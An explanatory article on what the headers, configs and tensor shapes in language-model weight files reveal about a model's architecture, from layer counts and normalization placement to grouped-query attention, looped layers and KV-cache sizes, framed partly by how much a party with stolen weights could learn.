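# What a language model's weight files show about its architecture and number formats

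## What a weight file contains

A large language model is a computer program whose behaviour depends mostly on its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Even a small model has about a billion of them. Developers save the weights to disk as named arrays, called tensors, usually with a small text file of settings. Some developers publish these files, which lets anyone download and run the model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the files of their leading models private. A rival or thief who obtained them could use the model at once, given enough hardware. It is less obvious how much they would learn about the model's design, or how much that knowledge would be worth.

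*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), treats a model and the knowledge used to design it as different assets. It defines an algorithmic insight as a technique, method or piece of design know-how that materially improves AI systems, and it excludes weights from that definition. According to the report, a weight file gives an adversary immediate use of one model, while an insight helps with every model the adversary builds afterwards, but only if the adversary has the compute, data and engineers to act on it. The two assets overlap, because the report's examples of insights include architectural designs, and a footnote acknowledges that access to weights can reveal some of the innovations behind them. Which innovations the weights reveal depends on what the files contain.

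### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are decoder-only transformers, which produce text one token at a time. A token is a word or a fragment of one. A separate component, the tokenizer, splits the input into tokens from a fixed vocabulary and replaces each with its number in that vocabulary. TinyLlama, a small open-weight model, is a useful example because it has few unusual parts. *Read a Hugging Face model config*, Modular's guide for programmers who want to run models on its software, lists TinyLlama's settings, including its vocabulary size of 32,000 tokens.

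The first tensor the model uses is the embedding, a table with one row for each token in the vocabulary. The model first replaces each input token with its row, which is a vector of 2,048 numbers in TinyLlama. The length of this vector is called the hidden size. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 22 in TinyLlama, with the same structure but different weights. Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward network, and a normalization step before each of them keeps the numbers in a steady range.

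Attention moves information between tokens. The layer multiplies each token's vector by three weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It then compares the token's query with its own key and the keys of all earlier tokens, turns the results into proportions that sum to one, and averages the values in those proportions. In symbols, token *i* receives

$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}$$

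where *q*, *k* and *v* are the queries, keys and values and *d* is the length of a key. Several attention heads do this in parallel. TinyLlama has 32, each with queries 64 numbers long. A fourth matrix combines their results into one vector of the hidden size, and the layer adds it to the vector the token already had.

The feed-forward network processes each token separately. It uses three matrices and a simple nonlinear function to expand the token's vector to 5,632 numbers and shrink it back to its original size. The layer also adds this result to the vector. After the last layer, an output head multiplies the vector by one more matrix to get a score for each of the 32,000 vocabulary entries. The software turns the scores into probabilities, picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

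Almost all of the weights are in the attention, feed-forward, embedding and output matrices. Each layer of TinyLlama-1.1B has about 9.4 million weights in its attention matrices and 34.6 million in its feed-forward matrices. The 22 layers total 969 million, and the embedding and output head add 131 million, which gives the 1.1 billion in the model's name.

### Tensor values, header, config and model code

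Information about a language model's design is in four places. The tensor values are the learned numbers. The header, at the front of a weight file, lists each tensor's name, shape, number format and location. The config is a small file of settings, and the model code is the program that determines which operations use the tensors and in what order.

People tend to start with the config, a short, readable text file named config.json on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. According to Modular, it contains the architectural settings but not the weights, the sequence of operations, or training settings such as the learning rate. Modular also advises programmers to check some entries against the actual dimensions of the weights, because a config may contain incorrect defaults.

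Qwen3, an open-weight model from Alibaba, shows why one source is seldom enough to reconstruct a model. Its config looks almost identical to that of Meta's Llama models. But Qwen3 normalizes its queries and keys before it compares them, and no field in the config records this, so a programmer who used the config alone would rebuild Llama instead. The header does show that the step exists, because each normalization has learned scale factors stored in their own tensors. It doesn't show where the step occurs. The model code does, placing it before the operation that encodes position. Other choices, such as the nonlinear function in the feed-forward network, don't affect any tensor's name or shape, so the config has to supply them.

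### Reading a safetensors header

The usual format for sharing weights is safetensors, which Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) describes as the default on its site. The layout is very simple. By the definition in the Safetensors documentation, the first eight bytes give the length of the header, the header follows as structured text, and everything after that is raw tensor data. Hugging Face's *Metadata Parsing* prints this entry from the header of GPT-2, an OpenAI model of 2019:

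```
"h.10.ln_1.weight": {
  "dtype": "F32",
  "shape": [768],
  "data_offsets": [223154176, 223157248]
}
```

The tensor's name comes first. In GPT-2's naming convention, "h" is the stack of layers, "10" is the eleventh layer (counting from zero), "ln_1" is the first normalization in that layer, and "weight" marks its scale factors. The "dtype" field gives the number format, here 32-bit floating point, which uses four bytes per number. The "shape" field gives the dimensions, here a single row of 768 numbers, one for each position in GPT-2's hidden vector. The two offsets mark where the tensor's data begin and end, counted from the end of the header. They are 3,072 bytes apart, which is 768 numbers times four bytes each.

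Safetensors' *tensor.rs*, part of the library's source code, rejects a file if the distance between a tensor's offsets does not match its shape and number format, or if there are gaps between tensors. The library does not check names in this way. They are free text, so they are informative only if a programmer chose informative ones.

The order of tensors in the file also doesn't reliably show the order of the layers. Another sample entry in the Hugging Face documentation describes an attention matrix from layer 2, with shape [768, 2304], whose data end at byte 548,090,880. The page uses it in an example for a different model, but the numbers fit GPT-2, whose file holds 137,022,720 four-byte numbers, or exactly 548,090,880 bytes. The last matrix in the file therefore comes from the third of GPT-2's twelve layers. Newer versions of the library sort tensors by number format and then by name,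 which puts layer 10 ahead of layer 2.

A program can read this information without downloading the weights. It requests the first eight bytes from a web server, which give the header's length, and then requests only the header. Developers split large models across many files, and an index lists which tensor is in which file. BLOOM, an open model released in 2022, takes up 352 GB in 72 files. Its headers alone show that it has 176 billion parameters and that each occupies two bytes. The library caps a header at 100 MB, and most are far smaller, so a list of a model's tensors is much easier to copy than the model. Someone with brief or limited access to a developer's servers might be able to copy only the list.

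Some tensors in a weight file are not learned weights. Hugging Face's count for GPT-NeoX-20B, an older open model, includes 184,549,376 single-byte entries besides its 20.6 billion 16-bit numbers. The model has 44 layers and a context of 2,048 tokens, so the number of single-byte entries fits one 2,048 × 2,048 table per layer that blocks attention to later tokens. The size of such a table can reveal a model's context length.

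### GGUF and pickle

Safetensors files normally come with a separate config file, while GGUF stores the settings and the weights in the same file. llama.cpp, an open-source project for running models on ordinary computers, introduced GGUF in August 2023, according to the entry *GGML Universal File (GGUF)* in PRONOM, the UK National Archives' register of file formats. A GGUF file opens with a list of labelled settings. The specification, ggml's *gguf.md*, defines standard labels for the number of layers, the hidden size, the numbers of attention heads and experts, and the constants for encoding position. The file also contains the tokenizer's vocabulary and can include the template that formats a conversation.

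The specification also recommends names for the transformer's tensors: "token_embd" for the embedding, "attn_q", "attn_k" and "attn_v" for a layer's query, key and value matrices, "ffn_up" and "ffn_down" for the feed-forward network, and "output" for the head. GGUF does not store the sequence of operations. It stores the name of an architecture, such as "llama" or "falcon", and the software that runs the model must supply the operations for that architecture. ggml lists an embedded description of the operations as a possible future extension. A GGUF file is also generally a conversion, and the program that makes it may reduce the precision of the weights or rearrange the rows of a matrix to make the model run faster, so the file does not always match what the developer saved.

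Before safetensors, most people shared models as pickle files. Pickle is Python's general method for saving objects of any kind, and a malicious pickle file can run code on the computer of whoever opens it. Hugging Face therefore built safetensors, whose files hold only a header and numbers. Since version 2.6, PyTorch, the most widely used library for training models, loads only tensors and approved types of object by default, according to NVIDIA's *dist_checkpointing package*. NVIDIA's example of a blocked object is the one that stores a Python program's command-line arguments, so a pickle file from a training run can contain the settings an engineer used to launch the run.

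### Training checkpoints

A checkpoint is the set of files that stores a model's weights at one moment. The checkpoints a developer saves during training are much larger than the version it deploys because they also store data for the optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the weights after each batch of data. Common optimizers, those in the Adam family, keep two running averages for every weight. *LLMTailor* (2026) reports that the resulting checkpoint is at least seven times the size of the 16-bit model. Each weight takes up 14 bytes instead of two: two for the 16-bit weight, four for a more precise master copy and four for each average. BLOOM's files are close to this ratio. Hugging Face's *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training* gives 2.3 TB for a full checkpoint and 329 GB for the 16-bit weights alone.

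The ratio can be lower than seven. The training system in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) saves a 32-bit master copy of the weights and the optimizer state, but no separate 16-bit weights. For a model with 166.7 billion parameters, the saved data total 1,863 GiB, a third of which is the master copy. That total is about six times the size of the weights in 16-bit form. *DataStates-LLM* (2026) points out that a developer needs the optimizer state to restart training properly. Running a finished model doesn't require it, so a deployed file can omit it.

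Most of that extra data would reveal little to a thief about the design beyond the type of optimizer, but the small files stored with it would reveal more. NVIDIA's *Checkpointing*, the manual page for a library that trains large models, lists what a checkpoint contains besides weights and optimizer state: the number of training samples so far, the state of the learning-rate schedule, the tokenizer, the position in the training data, and a text file with the complete configuration of the run. epfLLM's training software has a function that reads launch arguments from a saved checkpoint. Practice varies, and AMD's *Checkpoint management* notes that engineers can choose not to save some items, including optimizer state. Still, someone who copied a full training checkpoint from a system like NVIDIA's would have part of the training recipe, which a deployed file normally lacks.

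A developer's internal files might be harder to read, because the informative tensor names described above follow public conventions that internal files need not follow. Those conventions exist so that strangers can load each other's models. NVIDIA's training format is separate from Hugging Face's and needs a conversion step. nano-verl, a smaller training framework, keeps shards under NVIDIA's naming in one folder and files in Hugging Face's format in another. The epfLLM software includes a routine that fixes the order of query, key and value rows in checkpoints from its own earlier versions. Outsiders do not know which conventions the leading closed developers use. A developer could easily give its tensors meaningless names, and a reader would then have to work from shapes and values, which is slower but probably not very hard for a standard transformer.

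### How a practitioner reads a model

Sebastian Raschka, who draws widely used diagrams of model architectures, describes his process in *My Workflow for Understanding LLM Architectures* (2026). He starts with the developer's technical report, but finds that these reports are often less detailed than they used to be, especially those from industry laboratories. So he turns to the config file and the reference code in Hugging Face's transformers library, because code that runs the model correctly "doesn't lie". He says parts of the process could be automated, but he keeps it fairly manual because he considers working through a few models by hand one of the best exercises for learning how they work.

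Raschka's method suits models whose developers want others to run them. He says it does not really apply to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, whose weights and details are proprietary. Someone who obtained the files of such a model could use the first half of the method, which relies on the config and the header. Unless they had also taken the reference code, they would have to write their own and test it until the model produced sensible text.

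## Layer count, widths and normalization

A header shows a transformer's depth almost directly, because the tensor names include layer numbers, as in the GPT-2 header entry. In the naming convention most Hugging Face models follow, the first layer's query matrix is called "model.layers.0.self_attn.q_proj.weight". Numbering starts at 0, so a model whose highest layer number is 63 has 64 layers.

The shape of the embedding matrix gives the vocabulary size and the hidden size. Files differ in whether a matrix's input or output dimension comes first (GPT-2's put the input first, most newer ones the output), but the hidden size can be identified because it is also the length of the normalization vectors before each part of a layer. The other dimension of the feed-forward matrices is the feed-forward width, which can change partway through a model. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* lists a width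 of 6,144 in the first 15 layers and 12,288 in the last 20 for Gemma 4 E2B, a small Google model for phones, so multiplying one layer's parameter count by the number of layers can give the wrong total.

The vocabulary size is slightly less reliable, because developers often add unused rows to the embedding to reach a size that hardware handles efficiently. Inkling 2 Mini, which Thinking Machines Lab released in November 2026, has 200,058 tokens but 201,024 rows, according to Raschka. The tokenizer's files give the actual number of tokens.

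### Counting the weights of Granite 4.1 30B

IBM's Granite 4.1 30B, released in April 2026, is a good model for a full count because it is dense, meaning that every token uses all of its layers' weights. The model's card, IBM's *Granite-4.1-30B-Base*, lists 64 layers, a hidden size of 4,096, a feed-forward width of 32,768 and 32 attention heads, each 128 numbers long. Groups of four heads share one key and one value, so the key and value matrices are a quarter of the size of the query matrix. Raschka gives the vocabulary as 100,352. With those dimensions, the header should contain these tensors:

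| Tensor | Shape | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Query matrix | 4,096 × 4,096 | 16,777,216 |
| Key matrix | 1,024 × 4,096 | 4,194,304 |
| Value matrix | 1,024 × 4,096 | 4,194,304 |
| Attention output matrix | 4,096 × 4,096 | 16,777,216 |
| Three feed-forward matrices | 32,768 × 4,096 (one of them transposed) | 402,653,184 |
| Two normalization vectors | 4,096 each | 8,192 |
| **One layer** | | 444,604,416 |
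| **64 layers** | | 28,454,682,624 |
| Final normalization vector | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| Embedding | 100,352 × 4,096 | 411,041,792 |
| **Total** | | 28,865,728,512 |

The total is 28.87 billion, about 4% below the round number in the name. The feed-forward matrices account for 89% of it.

This count has no separate output head because IBM's card describes the input and output embeddings as shared (or "tied"), meaning that the model uses one matrix both to look up tokens at the start and to score them at the end. A separate head would add another 411 million weights and bring the total to 29.28 billion. Either total fits a model called "30B", so the published figure can't show which is right.

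The total size of the weight files can show whether a model stores an output head separately from its input embeddings. IBM's *granite-4.1-8b* lists four weight files, totaling 17.58 GB, for the 8B model in the same family, which has 40 layers, the same hidden size and a feed-forward width of 12,800. At two bytes per weight, the model would take up 16.76 GB with shared embeddings and 17.58 GB with a separate head. The files therefore almost certainly contain a separate head, even though the card for the 30B base model presents sharing as part of the architecture. That head could still be a copy of the embedding matrix, which a reader could check by comparing the values.

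Granite 4.2 30B, the successor from August 2026, has the same shapes, and IBM's card for it lists separate embeddings. *granite-4.2-30b-NVFP4*, a compressed copy published by the Hugging Face user vcruz305, lists 448 compressed matrices and 131 tensors left at 16 bits. The 448 matrices are seven in each of 64 layers. The 131 tensors fit a count of 128 normalization vectors in the layers, one after the last layer, the embedding and a separate output head. With shared embeddings there would be 130.

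The byte count of this copy is an even stricter test. Each compressed weight takes up half a byte, with a one-byte scale factor for every 16 weights, and everything else takes up two bytes per number. At these sizes, the shapes predict a total of 17,650,688,000 bytes, and vcruz305 measured 17,650,902,032. The difference of 214 KB is about the size expected for the headers of two files with this many tensors. An error of only 100 rows in the vocabulary would have changed the predicted total by 1.6 MB.

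Most published parameter counts are harder to check, because developers differ in what they include. Nanbeige 4.2 3B (July 2026) has 4 billion parameters in total and 3 billion without its embeddings. The "E2B" in Google's Gemma 4 E2B refers to 2.3 billion "effective" parameters, but the whole model has 5.1 billion. A count from a header includes every parameter in the file, so it is often higher than the number in the model's name.

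### RMSNorm and its placement

Each Granite layer has two normalization vectors. Like most current models, Granite uses RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each entry by a learned scale factor:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x)_i = g_i\,\frac{x_i}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} x_j^2 + \varepsilon}}$$

Here *d* is the length of the vector, and *ε* is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The weight file stores the scale factors *g* as a vector, and the config gives *ε*, which is 0.00001 in Granite 4.2. GPT-2 used an older method, LayerNorm, which first subtracts the mean of the entries and usually adds a learned offset at the end. A second vector named "bias" next to the scale factors is therefore evidence of LayerNorm. Its absence is weaker evidence of RMSNorm, because a developer can leave the offset out of LayerNorm.

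Models also differ in where they normalize. If *F* stands for either the attention part or the feed-forward network, the four common arrangements are:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{original post-norm:}\quad & x \leftarrow \mathrm{Norm}(x + F(x)) \\
\text{pre-norm:}\quad & x \leftarrow x + F(\mathrm{Norm}(x)) \\
\text{post-norm inside the residual:}\quad & x \leftarrow x + \mathrm{Norm}(F(x)) \\
\text{sandwich norm:}\quad & x \leftarrow x + \mathrm{Norm}(F(\mathrm{Norm}(x)))
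\end{aligned}
$$

*The Big LLM Architecture Comparison* (Raschka, 2025) traces how the placement of normalization has changed. The original 2017 transformer used post-norm. GPT-2 popularized pre-norm, which most later models adopted. OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, normalizes the output of each part before adding it to the vector, and Google's Gemma 3 normalizes both the input and the output of each part.

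Placement mainly affects how stable training is. Xiong and colleagues showed in 2020 that pre-norm gives better-behaved gradients at the start of training and works even without a careful warm-up, in which the learning rate rises gradually from a low value. The OLMo 2 team reported that its own placement made training more stable. Raschka points out that the team's published comparison also changed the normalization of queries and keys, so it's hard to tell how much the placement contributed. He thinks the extra normalization step in Gemma takes little compute and is at worst redundant.

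Counting the normalization vectors narrows down the placement. A sandwich model has four per layer, and the other three arrangements have two. This count excludes the vectors that normalize queries and keys, which are usually recognizable because they are only as long as one attention head. A normalization vector after the last layer makes the original post-norm unlikely, because post-norm already normalizes the last layer's output. Counting can't distinguish pre-norm from the OLMo 2 arrangement, because both have two vectors per layer and one at the end.

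The names can help, but they can also mislead. In Hugging Face's code for Llama and Granite, the two vectors are "input_layernorm" and "post_attention_layernorm". The second comes after attention and normalizes the input to the feed-forward network, so these are pre-norm models, even though the name suggests post-norm. In the code for OLMo 2 and Gemma 3, "post_attention_layernorm" instead normalizes the output of attention.

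Some tensor names don't show where normalization is applied. In vLLM, an open-source program for running models, the attention layer of Cosmos3 Edge has one normalization vector, named "norm", and a comment in the code identifies the layer as pre-norm. Without that code, a reader would have to try the possible placements and see which one produced sensible text. This would probably not take long, because there are only a few.

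### Multi-token prediction layers

Some weight files contain more layers than the developer advertises. A common reason is multi-token prediction (MTP), in which a model learns to predict one or more tokens beyond the next. The extra predictions can speed up generation. A small MTP layer drafts several tokens, the main model checks them together, and the software keeps the ones that pass.

Z.ai's GLM-5.1, for example, has 78 layers plus one MTP layer, according to *GLM-5.1-6layer (layer-trimmed, for training/serving infra testing)*, a page describing a cut-down copy for testing software. If a file numbers the MTP layer along with the others, the highest number plus one is 79. In the design GLM-5 borrowed from DeepSeek, the MTP layer can be identified by an extra matrix that combines the main model's last hidden vector with the embedding of the next token, which ordinary layers don't need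 to do.

The MTP layer probably also explains why GLM-5.2 has more parameters than Z.ai's headline figure. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks AI hardware, reports that the model's tensors add up to 753,329,940,480 parameters, while Z.ai gives 744 billion for the family. Three of the 78 layers have small feed-forward networks. Dividing the total among the other 75 and the MTP layer gives just under 10 billion parameters each, which is close to the gap of about 9 billion.

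Developers can replace or remove the MTP layer without changing the main model. Tencent released a 770-billion-parameter model in August 2026 with an MTP layer of 10 billion parameters. The November version, Hy4, has a backbone of the same size but replaces the MTP layer with a five-layer drafter of 3.3 billion parameters. Nous Research fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B and released the result without the original's MTP head, as Raschka notes. The absence of an MTP head from a file is therefore weak evidence that the developer trained without one.

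### N-gram and per-layer embedding tables

An embedding with far more rows than the vocabulary has tokens usually means that the model looks up n-grams (short sequences of *n* tokens) as well as single tokens. There are too many possible n-grams to give each its own row, so the software uses a hash function, a fixed rule that turns an n-gram into a row number, and several n-grams may share a row. Such a table can store a lot of information but adds little computation, because each token uses only a few rows.

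These tables can be very large. In Raschka's gallery, a 1.6-trillion-parameter model from Meituan has about 135 billion parameters in n-gram tables. An experimental Qwen model from August 2026 has 51 billion, alongside a core of 125 billion. Its table has about 320 million rows, so each row holds roughly 160 numbers. The header would show both dimensions of such a table but not the hash function, which is needed to tell which row belongs to which sequence.

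Gemma 4 E2B instead uses its extra embedding parameters to give each token a small additional vector for each of the model's 35 layers. Raschka explains in *Recent Developments in LLM Architectures* that the software looks up all of these vectors at once and then gives each layer its own slice. The embedding table therefore has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and its width depends on the number of layers. Google quotes the smaller "effective" size because the lookups take little compute. Raschka notes that no one has published comparisons with ordinary models of 2.3 or 5.1 billion parameters, so readers have to rely on Google's claim that the design is worthwhile.

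### Multiple residual streams

An ordinary transformer keeps one running sum of layer results for each token, which researchers call the residual stream. Hyper-connections, which Zhu and colleagues proposed in 2024, replace it with several parallel streams. If the rows of *X* are the streams, each attention or feed-forward part *F* updates them as follows:

$$X \leftarrow A X + b\,F(c^{\top} X)$$

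The vector *c* combines the streams into one vector of normal size, *F* processes it as usual, and *b* distributes the result back across the streams. The matrix *A* mixes the streams with each other. DeepSeek V4 has four streams, so *A* is only 4 × 4.

The benefit seems real but modest. Raschka reports that in the original experiments a 7-billion-parameter model matched the baseline's performance with about half the training tokens, while the arithmetic per token rose only from 13.36 to 13.38 billion operations. He cautions that the operation count leaves out the memory and data transfer needed for four streams, which may matter more in practice.

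A long series of unconstrained mixing matrices can amplify or shrink the signal unpredictably. DeepSeek's version, manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC), requires every entry of *A* to be non-negative and every row and column to sum to one, so that mixing redistributes the signal among the streams without amplifying it. It also keeps *b* and *c* non-negative and bounded. DeepSeek measured a 6.7% increase in training time with four streams in a 27-billion-parameter model.

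A reader would notice hyper-connections because their learned mappings add small tensors to every layer, with dimensions that depend on the number of streams. An ordinary transformer has no tensors like these. The constraint that makes hyper-connections stable in large models is harder to detect without the code, because the software enforces it with a calculation when the model runs, and the stored numbers need not satisfy it.

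### Looped layers

In a looped transformer, the file contains each layer once but the software runs some of the layers several times. The header gives the number of distinct layers. The depth that a token actually passes through is, as Raschka writes it, the layers before the loop, plus the layers in the loop times the number of passes, plus the layers after it. Z.ai's GLM-5.4, from November 2026, runs layers 1–26 once, layers 27–54 twice and layers 55–78 once, which gives 26 + 28 × 2 + 24 = 106 layer applications. Other models loop in different ways:

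| Model | Distinct layers | Layers that repeat | Layer applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanbeige 4.2 3B | 22 | All, two passes | 44 |
| Inkling 2 Mini | 24 | 12 in the middle, three passes | 48 |
| Dory1.0 4B (NVIDIA) | 36 | 20 in the middle, two passes | 56 |
| GLM-5.4 (Z.ai) | 78 | 28 in the middle, two passes | 106 |
| Ouro-Thinking 2.6B (ByteDance) | 48 | All, four passes | 192 |

Looping makes a model deeper without making its files larger, but the extra passes still require computation. Raschka explains that Nanbeige needs almost twice as much computation as a model that runs the same 22 layers once. Its developers also tried more than two passes and found that they slowed training for little benefit. In Inkling 2 Mini, each token uses 3.4 billion distinct weights, but repeated passes bring the number of weight uses to 5.4 billion. An estimate of the computation needed to run a looped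 model would be too low if it were based only on the tensors.

Some loops leave traces in the file. GLM-5.4 has a separate gate for each pass that controls how much of a layer's result enters the residual stream, so its looped layers presumably have an extra set of gate weights. Ouro has a learned gate that scores the result after each pass, which in principle lets the model stop early, although the published code always runs all the passes. Nanbeige only repeats the whole stack, so its tensors probably look just like those of an ordinary 22-layer model. With Dory and Ouro, the person running the model can change the number of passes.

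The layer count in a config or model card can be wrong or confusing. Dory has 36 layers in the usual sense, but its config lists 72 because it counts the attention and feed-forward parts separately. Ouro's card lists 24 layers and its config lists 48. Raschka uses 48 because the published code builds that many. The numbered tensors in the header would settle such a disagreement, but they wouldn't show how many times to run each layer.

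### Constants and activation functions

Some parts of a model's calculation have no learned weights, so a reader could get every tensor and loop right and still have a model that doesn't work properly. One such part is the feed-forward network's nonlinear activation function, for which the number of matrices gives a partial clue. Three matrices point to a gated network, in which the software multiplies two expanded versions of the vector together, and two point to a simpler network. But Granite and Gemma 4 both have three matrices and use different activation functions, SiLU and GELU.

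Granite models also multiply several quantities by fixed constants. In the config of one 8B Granite model, the multiplier for each layer's contribution to the residual stream is 0.22. Leaving it out would make each contribution about 4.5 times too large, and the output would probably be gibberish, which would reveal the mistake.

Other omissions are easier to miss. Raschka's gallery includes a 501-billion-parameter model from October 2026 that caps its final scores, or logits, at 30. The usual formula replaces each score *s* with 30 tanh(*s*/30), which leaves small scores almost unchanged and squeezes large ones towards the limit. The cap never changes which token has the highest score, so a reader who left it out and always picked the top token would get the same text as the developer. They would see a difference only when sampling from the probabilities or measuring them.

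## Attention variants and their tensors

Much of the recent change in open-weight models has been in attention, mainly to save memory. While a model generates text, the software stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in a KV cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. The cache normally grows with every token, and Raschka describes its size as one of the main constraints on reasoning models and agents, which work through very long texts. Most of the variants below shrink the cache, and most change the shapes or names of the tensors.

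### Multi-head and grouped-query attention

With several heads, the attention formula from the first section becomes

$$o_{i,h} = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}^{(h)}\, v_{j,g(h)}, \qquad a_{ij}^{(h)} = \frac{\exp(q_{i,h} \cdot k_{j,g(h)} / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_{i,h} \cdot k_{m,g(h)} / \sqrt{d})}$$

where *h* is a query head and *g(h)* is the key and value head that it uses. In full multi-head attention, every query head has its own. In grouped-query attention (GQA), several query heads share one key and one value, and in multi-query attention they all do. *KV-CoRE* (2026) treats full multi-head and multi-query attention as the two limiting cases of GQA. By the definition in *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026), which describes GQA as nearly universal in modern open models, consecutive query heads share a key.

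Key and value matrices that are narrower than the query matrix show that a model uses GQA, as in Granite 4.1 30B. In the small model that *VectraYX-Nano* (2026) describes, the query matrix is 512 × 512 and the key and value matrices are 512 × 128. The query matrix is four times as wide, so four query heads share each key.

*Scaling Parameter and Context in Attention* (2026) calculates the savings from sharing key and value heads. For *H* query heads of length *d* in groups of *g*, and a hidden size *D*, the number of attention weights falls from 4*HDd* to 2*H*(1 + 1/*g*)*Dd*, and the cache shrinks by a factor of *g*. The number of comparisons between queries and keys stays the same, because each query head still compares its query with every earlier token's key. GQA therefore reduces memory use and the time spent reading memory, but not the arithmetic for these comparisons.

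The evidence on how GQA affects quality is mixed. Raschka notes that it performed comparably to full multi-head attention in tests in the original GQA paper and the Llama 2 paper, but worse in DeepSeek's tests for its V2 model. Too much sharing seems to reduce quality. JetBrains tried several settings for its coding model Mellum2 and chose four key-value heads. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that eight slowed the model considerably under heavy use, while two gave insufficient quality.

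### The KV cache per token

For an ordinary GQA model, the cache holds one key and one value per layer for each key-value head. MiniMax M2.5, a 230-billion-parameter model from February 2026, has 62 layers and eight key-value heads of 128 numbers. At 16 bits, or two bytes per number, each token takes up

$$62 \times 2 \times 8 \times 128 \times 2 \text{ bytes} = 253{,}952 \text{ bytes} = 248 \text{ KiB}.$$

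At the config's maximum context of 196,608 tokens, the cache for a single conversation would take 46.5 GiB. Full multi-head attention would store separate keys and values for each of M2.5's 48 query heads, which would take six times as much memory, or 279 GiB.

The header is enough for this calculation. M2.5's key and value matrices each produce 1,024 numbers per token, and the total is the same however the software divides them into heads. The calculation assumes that the software stores each number in the cache in 16 bits, though it can also use lower precision.

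### The number of heads

Running the model correctly requires dividing the numbers into the right heads. The query matrix of Granite 4.1 30B, counted in the previous section, is 4,096 × 4,096. That fits 32 heads of 128 numbers, as IBM's card lists, but also 64 heads of 64. With heads of 64, the key matrix, which has 1,024 rows, would have 16 heads instead of eight. Both readings have four query heads per key head, so the shapes determine the ratio but not the number of heads. Choosing the wrong reading would split each query in the wrong places and change the attention proportions.

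The config for MiniMax's models sets the head length to 128, and the query matrix confirms it, with 6,144 rows for 48 query heads. The common method of dividing the hidden size by the number of heads would wrongly give 64, because the hidden size is 3,072. vLLM's *minimax_m2*, the code that runs these models, uses that method only if the config gives no head length.

Some models contain a tensor that shows the head size without the config. One such tensor holds the scale factors for QK-Norm, the normalization of queries and keys described earlier for Qwen3. In Raschka's Qwen3 code, this tensor is a vector as long as one head, so 128 entries mean a head size of 128.

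QK-Norm doesn't always reveal the head length. MiniMax normalizes the queries of all heads together, so its scale vectors have as many entries as the matrices have rows, 6,144 for the queries and 1,024 for the keys. Meta's Muse Spark Open, an 816-billion-parameter model from October 2026, uses what Raschka calls scaleless QK-Norm. It has no learned scale factors to store, so the header would show neither the head length nor that the step exists. Domyn Edge, a 4-billion-parameter model, learns a scale for the keys only, so its file has one scale vector instead of two.

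Another possible clue is a learned attention sink. The proportions in the attention formula must sum to one, so a head that finds nothing relevant still has to put its weight somewhere, often on the first token. A learned sink gives it somewhere harmless:

$$a_{ij}^{(h)} = \frac{\exp(q_{i,h} \cdot k_{j,g(h)} / \sqrt{d})}{\exp(z_h) + \sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_{i,h} \cdot k_{m,g(h)} / \sqrt{d})}$$

If a model stores one number *z* per query head, the length of the vector holding these numbers is the number of query heads. Recursive's 40-billion-parameter coding model, released in October 2026, is one of the models in Raschka's gallery with learned sinks.

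Many recent models also have an output gate, which multiplies the attention result by numbers between zero and one before attention's final matrix. Raschka (2026) explains in *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* that Arcee AI's Trinity uses one to reduce attention sinks, work better on long sequences and train more stably. Trinity gates every number separately, so its gate matrix doesn't show how many heads there are. Liquid AI and Poolside have released models with one gate per head, so their gate matrices have one output per head.

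Without any of these clues, a reader could try the usual head lengths of 64, 128 and 256, just as they could try different placements of normalization.

### Sliding-window attention

In sliding-window attention, each token attends only to a fixed number of recent tokens. For a text of *n* tokens and a window of *t*, the attention computation in a layer grows roughly with *nt* instead of *n*². The layer's cache also stops growing once the window is full. Developers usually mix these local layers with fewer global ones, which attend to the whole text. Google's Gemma 2 alternated the two and had a window of 4,096 tokens. According to Raschka, Gemma 3 went to five local layers for every global one and cut the window to 1,024 tokens.

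A cache figure that ignores the local layers' attention window can greatly overstate memory use in long contexts. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 has 39 local layers with eight key-value heads and nine global layers with four. Its keys are 192 numbers long and its values 128. Counting all 48 layers gives 217.5 KiB per token, the figure in Raschka's gallery. But the local layers account for 195 KiB of that, and their window is only 128 tokens, so once it fills, the cache grows by only 22.5 KiB per token. At a million tokens (1,048,576), the global layers would need 22.5 GiB and the local layers about 24 MiB.

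The window is a rule about which keys to read, so the tensors don't record its length. If all layers have the same shapes, the tensors also don't show which layers are local, and a reader needs the config or the model code to tell. This appears to be the case in Mellum2, where 21 of 28 layers have a window of 1,024 tokens and the cache figure is consistent with four key-value heads of dimension 128 in every layer. A window setting in the config doesn't always mean the model has a window. In MiniMax's config, the setting is "null".

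In other models, the pattern is visible because the developers size the two kinds of layer differently. In MiMo-V2.5, the local layers have twice as many keys as the global ones. StepFun's Step 3.5 Flash has 96 query heads in its local layers and 64 in its global ones. Domyn Edge has heads of 64 numbers in its local layers and 256 in its global ones. A reader could use the header to sort each model's layers into two groups, but would not find the window length there. The larger group is probably the local one, because developers use more local layers than global ones.

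Developers disagree about how much sliding windows reduce quality. Raschka reports that Google found very little effect in its tests for Gemma 3. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) reports a larger effect at long context lengths. MiniMax converted some layers to sliding windows and continued training for hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens, with several ratios and layouts. The score on MMLU, a standard test of general knowledge, hardly changed, going from 85.5 to 85.6. On one task from RULER, a long-context test, both versions scored 99 with 32,000 tokens, but with 128,000 tokens the score fell from 90 with full attention to 72 with windows.

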